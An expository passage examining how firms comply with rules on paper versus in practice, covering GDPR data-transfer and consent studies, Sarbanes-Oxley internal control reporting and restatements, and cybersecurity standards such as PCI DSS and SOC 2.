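Some researchers have observed the data itself instead of interviewing people, and a court ruling gave them a good opportunity. Under an agreement called Privacy Shield, certified American firms could receive personal data from the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down on 16 July 2020 with immediate effect, as Bruegel's *New challenges to transfers of personal data from the EU* describes. The court had struck down an earlier agreement in 2015. Both times, according to *Schrems III*, it asked whether Europeans' data would get protection "essentially equivalent" to that under EU law, especially against surveillance. The court thus examined what could happen to the data instead of deferring to a formal certification scheme.

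After the ruling, firms could no longer rely on Privacy Shield, and anyone could check whether a firm's privacy policy still cited it. *Automating the GDPR Compliance Assessment for Cross-border Personal Data Transfers* (2021) examined the policies of the 110 leading outside services to which apps sent data. Almost six months after the ruling, 52% still relied on Privacy Shield. The study also assessed 10,080 popular free apps from the Spanish version of Google's app store and found that 56% failed at least some of the rules on disclosing transfers abroad, because their policies omitted the transfers or were ambiguous or inconsistent about them.

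A firm can correct its policy without changing where the data goes. Zac, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance*, therefore used tools from security research to observe the data flows of more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish store after the ruling, and found that these diverged from the apps' stated policies. They estimate that the usual legal research methods, which rely on what firms report about themselves, may miss over 70% of privacy violations.

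This is a measured case of policy-practice decoupling, and it is much stronger evidence than the interviews. It covers one duty in one country's app store after an abrupt change in the law, so the 70% may not hold elsewhere. It also doesn't show intent, because developers commonly build in advertising and analytics code written by other companies, and some may not know where that code sends the data.

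The GDPR requires an affirmative act for consent, so cookie banners can't rely on silence or pre-ticked boxes. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos examined 1,426 European websites whose banners used a framework designed by the online advertising industry. They compared what visitors chose with what the banner recorded and passed on to advertisers. On 141 sites the banner recorded consent before the visitor made a choice, 236 sites pre-selected options, and 27 stored consent after the visitor had refused. Of the 560 sites they tested most thoroughly, 54% had at least one suspected violation.

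According to *The TCF doesn’t really A(A)ID* (2026), authorities found that this framework itself infringed European data protection law, and its designers have repeatedly updated it, most recently in a version dated March 2026. Before that finding, a firm could have believed that using the framework made it compliant. When many firms rely on the same vendor or template, a mistake in it affects all of them.

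Firms have about 30 days to respond when people ask to see the data held about them. Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 270 technical papers on privacy laws, including several whose researchers had sent such requests and waited for replies. Estimates of the share that missed the deadline range from about 24 to 46% for websites and from 19 to 28% for mobile apps. One study found that a reminder email reduced the failures to 20%, which suggests that some firms had neglected the request rather than resisted it.

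A timely response to a request for personal data can still be inadequate. In one study, 82% of users wanted to see what firms had inferred about them, but only 39% of the responses included those inferences. Other researchers used publicly available information to pose as someone else and request that person's data. In one such test, 60 of 150 organizations handed over personal data. A response within the deadline can thus satisfy the rule and still breach someone's privacy.

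### Breaking a clear rule and satisfying a vague one

These studies and Waldman's interviews describe different kinds of failure.

| Duty | How clear it is | Typical failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer access requests on time | Clear | A late answer or none | Tests: about 24–46% of websites |
| Obtain consent by an affirmative act | Mostly clear | A banner records consent that nobody gave | Tests: suspected violations on 54% of 560 sites |
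| Disclose transfers abroad | Mostly clear | The policy is silent or wrong, or the data flows contradict it | Tests: 56% of 10,080 apps failed on their policies alone |
| Assess the impact of risky processing | Clear that an assessment must exist, vague about its quality | A completed form that changes nothing | Interviews |
| Protect data by design | Vague | The privacy team approves an unchanged product | Interviews |

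Researchers have counted failures under the clear duties because those can be counted. No comparable rate exists for data protection by design, so the evidence doesn't show that firms treat vague duties worse. The high rates do show that clarity alone doesn't produce compliance. Legal endogeneity doesn't explain why a website breaks the law by ignoring an access request, but weak enforcement and carelessness are enough to explain it.

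Closer inspection will find more late answers and false consents, but it may find nothing wrong with a company's impact assessments, because the company has done what the text requires. Waldman wants clearer rules, which would turn some empty paperwork into plain violations. But the app studies suggest that many firms would break those rules unless someone checked the data flows as well as the documents.

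Organizations can also comply fully with a clear rule without achieving its goal. Even if every consent banner recorded every choice correctly, people would still face far more choices than they could think about. The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor estimated that an average user would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Birrell and colleagues conclude that the technical research makes a strong case against relying on people to manage their own privacy. Even a perfectly honest consent system would then be an example of means-ends decoupling.

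### What the GDPR changed

If compliance were only symbolic, the GDPR should have cost firms money without changing what they did with data. Johnson finds good evidence of the costs. Firms' profits suffered, and investors put less venture capital into technology firms. Smaller companies were hit harder than large ones, and the market for data services became more concentrated, which is roughly what we should expect if vendors' templates and large legal departments make compliance cheaper for big firms.

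But firms also changed their conduct, which suggests that compliance was not purely symbolic. Several studies found that firms collected and used less data after the GDPR, which Johnson reads as a sign of objective improvements in privacy. Websites gave fewer outside companies access to their visitors, though only for a short time. Foreign firms serving Europeans sometimes complied better than European ones, perhaps because fines depend on worldwide revenue, not just EU sales.

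The GDPR applied across the whole EU on the same day, and many firms adopted its standards worldwide, so researchers struggle to find an unaffected comparison group for these estimates. The law also limits the data that researchers can see. Recorded tracking may have fallen partly because the records now include only people who consented.

The preprint *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* reported that a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and attributed the loss to the regulation. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the paper had no control condition and left out a key variable, so it probably overestimated the effect. The same caution should apply to studies that credit the GDPR with improvements.

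### Enforcement and the proposed reform

By September 2022 regulators had issued 1,279 publicly known fines worth about €2 billion, according to Johnson. Most were for €10,000 or less, so a typical firm could expect a small fine, if any. The seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google, and regulators in Luxembourg and Ireland imposed about 70% of the total value. In May 2023 Meta received a fine of €1.2 billion, the largest until then, for processing Europeans' data in the United States.

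That fine concerned transfers of data across the Atlantic, which either happen or don't. Regulators have also punished failures of data protection by design, but this is easier when the failure is visible. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million under Article 25 in November 2022, after the details of hundreds of millions of Facebook users had appeared online. Capita's fine in 2025 also followed a breach. Regulators are much less likely to investigate a badly designed product that collects too much data but leaks none.

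More recent cases have increased the legal risk. In *Bindl v. Commission*, in January 2025, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission itself to compensate a person for an unlawful data transfer. The person had lost control over personal data but suffered no financial loss, and Satish thinks the ruling may make large class actions possible. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* that a Microsoft subsidiary received a record fine in 2026 over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr.

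The EU is considering a lighter version of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the rules on cookies and other digital laws. Its supporters say it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data, clarify when data counts as pseudonymized, and make it easier to train AI on personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The package would also change how firms report security incidents (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

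The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would simplify the rules while maintaining high standards, but Netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) described it as weakening data protection. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the camps were far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

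Cutting paperwork need not weaken privacy if the paperwork did little to protect it. Little is lost by dropping a form that stays in a firm's files, but weakening the right of access would matter more, because that right is one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a firm holds about them. Uber drivers have used it to defend their rights as workers. The European Trade Union Institute studied the Commission's proposal and concluded that it would weaken employees' data protection rights. Reporting on the study in November 2026, netzpolitik.org warned that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover. The Commission drafted the proposal without first doing a comprehensive impact assessment.

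## Sarbanes-Oxley: firms reporting on their own controls

Privacy researchers had to observe apps' data flows to check firms' privacy policies, but in American financial reporting, companies sometimes supply the evidence themselves. A company that finds a material error in its published accounts has to issue a correction, called a restatement, and the error often shows that its safeguards had failed. Researchers can then look up what the company said about those safeguards at the time.

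Companies make such statements because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Congress passed it in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom disguised their true performance and collapsed.

### What executives and auditors must state

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood. They also state that they are responsible for the company's controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiencies.

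Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. Under 404(a), management must every year assess whether these controls are effective. Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor must attest to that assessment. Congress later exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's attestation, and many newly public ones for up to five years, but management at these companies must still assess the controls.

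The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to oversee auditors. Under the standard, effective controls give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are reliable, and a company with even one material weakness cannot call its controls effective. A material weakness is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected. Auditors don't have to quantify that possibility. A weakness can exist without any misstatement, so a company with accurate accounts can still have ineffective controls.

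The assessment describes the controls as of the last day of the financial year. A company that finds a weakness in March and fixes it well before the end of December can truthfully report in its annual assessment that its controls are effective.

### One control, from paper to opinion

A hypothetical company sells large machines and may count a sale only once the customer has the machine. A sales team that is short of its annual target may be tempted to record January's deliveries in December. To prevent this, the company writes down a control. Early each month, the financial controller checks a list of all invoices above $100,000 from the last five days of the previous month against signed delivery notes, removes any sale without one, and signs the list.

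The auditor starts from the accounts and asks what could go wrong with them. Revenue is an obvious candidate, so the auditor follows one sale from the order to the ledger, using the same documents as the staff. This procedure, called a walkthrough, usually gives the auditor enough evidence to judge the control's design, meaning whether it would work if a competent person performed it as written. Here it might not, because a salesperson could stay under the threshold by splitting the sale of one machine into three invoices of 90,000 dollars, so the company lowers the threshold.

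Next, the auditor tests whether the control operates. The auditor can ask the controller about it, watch the controller do it, inspect the signed lists, or repeat the comparison with the original delivery notes. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest, and asking alone is not enough. Inspecting a signed list may show only that someone signed it. Suppose the auditor repeats the comparison for six months and finds that two signed lists include machines that were still in the factory.

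The auditor then judges how large an error could get through and whether another control, such as a precise year-end stock count, would catch it. If no other control would, and the flaw remains at the end of the year, the flaw is a material weakness. Management must then report that its controls are ineffective, and the auditor issues an adverse opinion.

In principle, this is a much better check than the one American courts applied to grievance procedures. The design test checks for means-ends decoupling and the operating test checks for policy-practice decoupling, at least where the goal is accurate accounts. But investors see only the conclusion and a description of any material weakness. If the auditor only inspected signatures, the published opinion would read the same as one based on thorough testing.

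### What restatements reveal

AS 2201 lists a restatement that corrects a material error as an indicator of a material weakness. A restatement is not conclusive, since reasonable assurance allows for some failures, but it gives researchers a later event that casts doubt on a particular company's claim to have complied. They lack such an event in employment and privacy law.

In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied restating companies whose original errors they could link to control weaknesses. They found that only 32.4% had disclosed a weakness in their Section 404 reports for the misstated periods, and that this proportion fell over time. The rest had reported effective controls, and their auditors had agreed.

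Companies were less likely to report an existing control weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for other services. A company about to sell shares has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Fees for other services could make an auditor reluctant to upset the client, and experiments in other industries have found that how auditors are paid affects what they report.

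Companies were more likely to report their weaknesses if they were in poor financial health, had previously reported weaknesses or restated their accounts, or had recently changed their auditor or managers. They were also more likely to do so if the auditor had put in more effort. New managers can blame a weakness on their predecessors instead of having to criticize their own work.

These patterns suggest that incentives matter, but they don't show that anyone lied. Some of the factors affect whether people find a weakness and others affect whether they disclose it, so Rice and Weber ran further analyses to separate the two. They caution that their result for large audit firms may not apply beyond restating companies, because auditors influence whether a company restates.

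### The penalty for candour

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no evidence that companies that hid a weakness fared worse after a restatement than those that had warned investors, though one would expect them to. They studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported material weaknesses and 525 had not. Of the 525, 314 later acknowledged that they had had weaknesses. So about 30% of the 448 companies that ever acknowledged weaknesses did so in time to warn investors.

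Companies that had given a warning mostly did worse. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the differences:

| Consequence of the restatement | Added likelihood for companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | about 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15–26% |
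| New auditor | 6–9% |

Rice and colleagues note that the evidence on SEC sanctions is weaker than the rest. All the comparisons allow for the size of the misreporting, how long it lasted and how the stock market reacted to the restatement.

In the earlier sanction model, fines failed to motivate firms when regulators could barely tell good conduct from bad. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that disclose weaknesses in their controls are more likely to be penalized than those that don't, so heavier penalties after restatements would make silence more attractive.

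However, companies also have some incentive to report a weakness, because reporting it may lead them to fix it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with a weakness has a 10% chance of having to restate its accounts. After a restatement, its chance of being sued is 30% if it had kept quiet about the weakness and 35% if it had reported it. Repairing the weakness halves the chance of a restatement.

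| What the company does | Chance of a restatement and a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Repairs the weakness without reporting it | 1.5% |
| Reports and repairs it | 1.75% |
| Does neither | 3% |
| Reports it but does not repair it | 3.5% |

Repairing a weakness quietly is best for the company and often good for investors too. It is also lawful if the company finishes the repair before the end of the year. But if the repair is expensive or will take too long, the company must report the weakness, which exposes it to more blame if an error emerges later.

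Executives can avoid this dilemma by not looking very hard for weaknesses in their controls. Under Section 302, they certify that the report contains no falsehoods they know of, so a shallow evaluation lets them sign honestly. Their auditors have a similar reason not to press them, because auditors were also more likely to lose their position when a weakness had been reported before the restatement.

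### Does lost deniability explain it?

Rice and colleagues suggest that a company that has reported a weakness can no longer plausibly claim it was unaware of the problem. This is consistent with the lawsuits, because investors who sue for securities fraud generally have to show that the defendants knew the truth or were reckless about it, and an earlier report of a weakness helps them show this.

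Other findings fit the lost-deniability explanation less well. The largest difference was in the replacement of executives, which requires no proof of knowledge, although a board may well be harsher on managers who knew about a weakness and failed to fix it. Rice and colleagues also found that, in cases with evidence of intentional misstatement, penalties were still more likely for companies that had disclosed. If lost deniability were the whole explanation, an earlier disclosure should matter less in these cases, since other evidence already suggests that the managers knew.

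The two groups may also have differed from the start. According to Rice and Weber's earlier study, companies that report weaknesses tend to be in worse financial health and to have had control problems before. Boards dismiss executives and shareholders sue at such companies for many reasons. The statistical controls capture how serious the misstatement was, but perhaps not how badly managers ran the rest of the business.

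The evidence that failing to report weaknesses went unpunished is therefore stronger than the evidence that reporting them caused the extra penalties. The lack of punishment alone gives executives little reason to report a weakness, since disclosure is embarrassing and tends to alarm lenders and investors.

Fraud is another possible reason for not reporting weaknesses. A later study by Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis linked material weaknesses to frauds that came to light afterwards. In a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017), Ege suggested that this link might explain some companies' reluctance to report. Managers who are falsifying the accounts have an interest in hiding the weakness that allows them to do it.

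### Weaknesses that auditors find late

Many of the companies may have stayed silent for a more innocent reason. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk in a Constrained Control Testing*, argues that auditors often lack the time and staff to find weaknesses in the year they arise. When auditors discover one weakness late in an audit, the standards let them decide whether to search for others immediately or wait until the next audit.

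Calvin examined 8,648 annual company records from 2004 to 2013. When auditors reported a weakness at a company one year, they were more likely to report new ones there the next year. Those new weaknesses were associated with errors in the previous year's accounts, which implies that they already existed that year.

For a smaller group of companies that restated their accounts, Calvin compared the part of the accounts that was wrong with the part affected by the reported weakness. They matched in about 4% of cases in the year of the error and in 15 to 23% of cases a year later. Some of this increase could be hindsight, because auditors know where to look once an error comes to light. But if Calvin is right, penalties for not reporting weaknesses would do little for companies whose auditors had followed the rules and not yet found the problem, and longer deadlines or more audit staff would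 help more.

### The companies that never restated

Restating companies are an unrepresentative sample of companies with weak controls, as Rice and Weber acknowledge. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies with material weaknesses, 600 report and repair them, and 5% of those companies (30) later restate. The other 400 do not report theirs, and 15% of them (60) restate. A researcher who studied only the 90 restating companies would find that a third had reported their weaknesses, close to Rice and Weber's 32.4%, even though 60% of all 1,000 had.

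The bias could also run the other way. Companies with auditors who defer to them may avoid both reporting weaknesses and correcting errors, in which case unreported weaknesses are more common than the restatements suggest. A falling share of early warnings among restating companies could also mean either that more companies were hiding weaknesses or that those reporting them had become better at preventing errors. The 32.4% still holds for the companies that did restate, about two-thirds of which had told investors that their controls worked.

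### Whether the auditor's attestation helps

Under 404(b), an outside auditor tests management's report on its controls. In a 2011 study required by Congress, SEC staff concluded that this testing had generally revealed deficiencies that management had not disclosed. A 2009 study by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues followed companies that had reported deficiencies and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. Around the time of the clean opinion, the return investors demanded for holding these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points, adjusted for market movements. This suggests that investors valued the opinion, though they may partly have been responding to the correction of the deficiencies.

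Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the savings and costs of exempting small companies between 2007 and 2014. The companies saved 388 million dollars in audit fees, but failing to fix weaknesses reduced their operating performance by 719 million dollars, nearly twice as much. Undisclosed weaknesses also delayed a fall of 935 million dollars in their market value. This figure shouldn't simply be added to the loss in performance, because an overpriced share harms the buyer but benefits the seller.

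McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their working paper *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (2019, revised 2024). In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below 100 million dollars from having an auditor attest to their internal controls. McCallen and colleagues compared how reporting changed at these companies and at companies that still needed an attestation, and found no significant difference in the weaknesses that management disclosed or in the quality of the accounts.

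Both studies may be right about the periods they cover. Auditors now consider a company's controls even when they don't have to give an opinion on them, and companies that lost the requirement in 2020 already had controls that auditors had tested. Companies with little revenue also have fewer sales to misstate, so an exemption is less likely to cause harm there, and the result may not hold for larger companies.

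When small companies assess their own controls, they often report that the controls are ineffective. In recent years, about 42% of companies in the smallest filing category did so, compared with about 16% of medium-sized companies and 5% of the largest, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Many small companies have too few accountants to separate duties properly, so a weakness is hard to deny.

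About a quarter of companies in the smallest category had reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with 0.4% of those in the largest. Disclosure can become routine paper compliance when it never leads to repair. In 2019 the SEC fined four companies between $35,000 and $200,000 each for control failures that had lasted seven to ten years (Whalen and Manyak 2020, *SOX 404 Disclosures*). The companies had kept reporting the weaknesses without fixing them.

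### Less testing, then more inspection

Audit fees rose steeply when Section 404 took effect. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard on control audits with one based more explicitly on risk, which is now AS 2201. It directs auditors towards the areas where a material error is most likely. They need not test controls whose failure could not plausibly cause a material error, or search for lesser deficiencies. They can rely on what they learned in earlier years and on some work by the company's own staff, if those staff are competent and objective. The 2011 SEC study found that compliance costs fell significantly afterwards.

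In principle, this moves effort from documenting minor checks to examining important ones. It also leaves more to the auditor's judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell good judgement from cost-cutting.

Whalen and Manyak show that auditors' adverse opinions fell from 15.9% of attestations for the 2004 financial year to 3.5% for 2010. The rate had already fallen to about 12.6% for 2005, before the new standard. Companies may have improved their controls, auditors may have become more lenient, or both.

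In 2010, PCAOB inspectors began checking whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls, and found many cases in which they did not. The share of adverse opinions then rose to 6.7% for 2016. This was probably because auditors looked harder once someone was checking their work, which would mean that some of the clean opinions around 2010 were undeserved. But controls could have become worse in those years, and companies were also adapting to a control framework revised in 2013.

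### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The United States is strengthening the rules for audit firms while proposing to require attestations for far fewer companies. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved amendments to the PCAOB's new standard on audit firms' own quality control, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Minor changes to AS 2201, which the SEC approved in 2024 and the PCAOB postponed in 2025, take effect the same day.

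The SEC proposed the larger change in May 2026. It would limit the attestation requirement to companies that have filed reports for at least five years and whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years running. Companies with as little as $75 million in publicly held shares can now need an attestation, depending on their revenue. The change would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those now covered. Management would still have to assess the controls, and executives would still have to certify the reports.

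The SEC argues that the companies still covered make up 93.5% of the market by value, and that analysts and large investors already watch many of the newly exempt ones. It put the cost of attestation at $210,000 per company per year in 2019. A 2025 study by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that complying with the Act costs large companies more in total but costs small ones more relative to their size.

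The law professor Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal, partly because it would make having no attestation the default for about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed. He also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the authority to do this. The Center for Audit Quality, whose members in the audit profession would lose work, stresses that strong controls are valuable to investors.

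The proposal would exempt 1,596 companies, many of them unlike the companies that Ge and colleagues and McCallen and colleagues studied. Of the companies it would exempt, 964 are currently in the SEC's largest category. Companies in that category seldom report weaknesses, which the SEC takes as a sign that attestation may do less for them. The SEC concedes, however, that their controls may be good partly because auditors have been testing them.

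Companies could still pay for an attestation voluntarily. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies did so in 2024, although the SEC expects that companies already used to the process may be more willing to continue.

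## Cybersecurity: checklists, certificates and reasonable security

Researchers could use restatements to check what companies had said about their financial controls, but security failures leave no such dependable trace. A company with no known breaches may have good defences, but it may also have weak defences that no capable attacker has tested, or an intruder it has not detected. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) points out that some intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone notices, while the American standard for electricity companies required them to keep only 90 days of event logs.

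Unlike accidents at a chemical plant, attackers also react to defences. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, mention interviews in which burglars said that an alarm sticker put them off. The sticker works even if the house has no alarm, but a signal like that would work less well against someone who can easily try thousands of networks until they get into one. A published standard can even help attackers. The electricity rules impose fewer controls on smaller power producers, and an expert who had helped write them told Stevens and colleagues that attackers could use public information to find the facilities with the fewest controls.

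### How "reasonable" becomes a list

The security rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, gives hospitals a duty much like the one in Article 32 of the GDPR. They may use any measures that "reasonably and appropriately" implement the rule's standards, and the rule names no particular technology. Staff need more specific guidance, and outsiders need something they can check, so organizations turn to lists of controls written by others.

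Companies that accept credit cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa led the development of the first version in 2004, and two years later five card companies formed a council to manage the standard. The 2016 version contained 851 controls. Large merchants pay a qualified assessor to inspect them, while small ones can usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The merchant's bank and the card companies read the results.

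Software companies that sell to other businesses usually need a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The company pays an accounting firm to examine its security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Customers read the report before they buy, and sometimes send their own questionnaire. Unlike the card standard, SOC 2 has no fixed list of controls, and each company describes its own, so honest reports on different companies should differ.

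| Standard | Who writes it | Who checks | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075, for agencies that hold federal tax data | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | The IRS | Loss of access to the data, though agencies can get repeated six-month waivers |
| PCI DSS | A council of card companies | Qualified assessors | Fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and possibly the right to process cards |
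| NERC CIP, for electricity companies | A committee drawn from 30 companies and municipalities | Regional bodies, every three years | Up to $1 million a day |
| SOC 2 | The AICPA | An accounting firm the company hires | No fine, but customers may go elsewhere |

### Following the list to the letter

Stevens and colleagues asked what could still go wrong at an organization that followed every line of a standard. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in security audited the first three standards in the table. For the electricity standard, they audited only the document on managing systems. At least three of them read each standard, and they kept only the problems they all agreed on. This left 148 problems, with 81 in the tax standard, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the electricity standard.

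Some rules were out of date. The tax standard required users to change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this leads people to write new passwords down near their desks. An agency that followed this rule was less secure than it might have been without it. Other rules omitted necessary steps. For example, technicians had to restore the system from a backup after an attack, but did not have to check whether the attacker had already infected the backup.

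Many rules did not specify who should act or when. The tax standard called for a review of the access policy after any "significant change" but did not define "significant" or name a reviewer, so a recruiter with no security training could have done the review. The card standard set no deadline for fixing flaws found in a simulated attack. Such vagueness has contributed to violations. When the electricity regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations, it named confusion about who was responsible for which task as a key problem.

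A few rules discouraged good practice. Under the card standard, assessors made extra checks on automated monitoring only at firms that used it, so a firm could avoid the checks by not having the tool. The expert on the electricity rules described a larger problem of the same kind. Companies hesitated to install a central log server because they could be fined over each additional device. They could also be fined for weaknesses they found and reported themselves, much as companies that disclosed weak financial controls fared worse after a restatement.

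To check their findings, the researchers showed 49 of the 148 problems to four compliance experts, who confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 problems they saw in the tax and card standards, but only one of nine in the electricity standard, where the expert said that other documents in the same set filled many of the gaps. He had written some of those standards, so he was well informed but also inclined to defend them. The sample also favoured the most serious problems, so 36 out of 49 is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of all 148 that were real.

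This is a plain case of means-ends decoupling, since the researchers assumed perfect compliance and looked only for what it would fail to achieve. They did not measure breaches, and a standard with 46 flaws may still leave an organization much safer than it would be with no standard. Two of the rejected findings support this, because the New York City officials who reviewed the tax standard said their agency already encrypted whole tax records and ran fuller background checks than the text required. A later paper, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), studied organizations that add their own measures to fill the gaps in mandatory standards.

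Whether an organization does this depends partly on how it reads the standard. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has insisted that compliance programmes were never meant to be audit checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors go through them line by line.

### A certificate in September, a breach in November

Inspections also encourage bursts of effort. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one IRS inspection, and electricity companies often spend a year preparing for theirs. A card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that firms tend to put off repairs and then assign one or two people to them full-time for the last 30 to 40 days. Some organizations neglect maintenance again once the inspectors leave.

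The American retailer Target passed its card audit in September 2013. In November attackers broke in and went on to steal the details of about 40 million payment cards. Staff of a US Senate committee reported in 2014 that the attackers had used a contractor's stolen credentials and moved from less sensitive parts of Target's network to those that held customers' data. Several years later, Stevens and colleagues interpreted the card standard as still allowing a firm to pass with no security controls outside the network segment that held card data. They reported this flaw to the standard's council, which removed it from the next version.

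Target's breach does not prove that its certificate was worthless. A fair test of certification would compare breach rates at certified firms and similar uncertified firms. Even that comparison could mislead, because firms that seek certificates may hold more valuable data and attract more attacks.

### Security technology in 5,000 hospitals

Angst and colleagues followed American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882, or about 80% of the national total. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, including firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and iris scanners. They then matched these counts with 938 publicly reported breaches.

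Angst and colleagues wanted to separate hospitals that had worked the technology into their routines from those that had adopted it for show. No records distinguished the two, so they had to infer the difference. They first used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the nine years. They then tested whether seven characteristics that organization theory links to symbolic adoption predicted a hospital's group.

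Angst and colleagues labelled one group of hospitals symbolic adopters and the other substantive adopters. As they had expected, symbolic adopters were more likely to be small, old, for-profit or religious, to belong to a small health system, and to be slow to take up new information technology generally. Only the seventh characteristic, being a teaching hospital, went against their expectations. They had expected teaching hospitals to neglect security in favour of research and training, but these hospitals were more often substantive adopters.

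Across all hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period, and the association did not weaken over time. Among symbolic adopters, each additional technology was also associated with odds that grew about 6% faster every year, compared with 2% among substantive adopters, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the model, a typical symbolic adopter's estimated chance of a breach in 2013 was 38 percentage points higher than a substantive adopter's.

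Despite its size, the difference must describe very few hospitals, because only 121 of the 5,882 had a breach in 2013. If the model roughly reproduces that total, the symbolic group cannot have contained many more than 300 hospitals, about 5% of the sample. The researchers also counted a breach at a health system as a breach at every hospital in it, so a single incident could add dozens of breached hospitals to the data.

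A more basic problem with the labels is that the model formed the groups from the hospitals' breach records, so a worsening record in one group is unsurprising. The independent evidence is that six characteristics predicted group membership, but most of them fit another explanation equally well. A small, old hospital with outdated computers may be doing its best with too little money. Angst and colleagues list scarce resources among the reasons for symbolic adoption, which makes it hard to distinguish a hospital that pretends from one that cannot cope. The difference between 6% and 2% is also small compared with the margins of error, so it may be due to chance.

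The finding that technology did not reduce breaches is better supported, though it is open to interpretation. Angst and colleagues checked whether breaches had led hospitals to buy technology afterwards, and their results barely changed. They suggest that publicity about new defences may attract hackers, or lead them to think that a hospital has something worth stealing. Better security could also make a hospital's record look worse, because a hospital with an intrusion detection system can discover and report breaches that other hospitals miss.

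### Reports that all read the same

The number of SOC 2 reports grew quickly as software companies began to sell help in getting them, and some accountants warned in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026) that speed was damaging the reports' credibility. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has since acknowledged the problem. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), one risk is that auditors violate professional standards by failing to tailor their work to each client and produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

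A customer who receives one of these reports has little chance of spotting the fault, because a copied risk assessment can look sensible on its own. The AICPA therefore told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, that looking at a single file is often not enough. If they see warning signs such as an implausibly short timetable, they may compare about five audits from different partners. This takes little work and is a good test, because copied assessments lack the variation expected between clients, but it still relies on accountants to police each other.

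Contracts can also weaken an audit before it begins. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns auditors that agreements letting a software vendor influence an audit's scope, timing or evidence can threaten their independence.

The most detailed accusations concern Delve, an American start-up that sold compliance software and raised $32 million in 2025. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post by people who say they worked at client companies, alleges that the company supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and drafted the auditors' conclusions for them. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were allegedly almost identical. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The allegations remain unproven,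 and the accusers are unhappy customers whose anonymity prevents anyone from questioning them.

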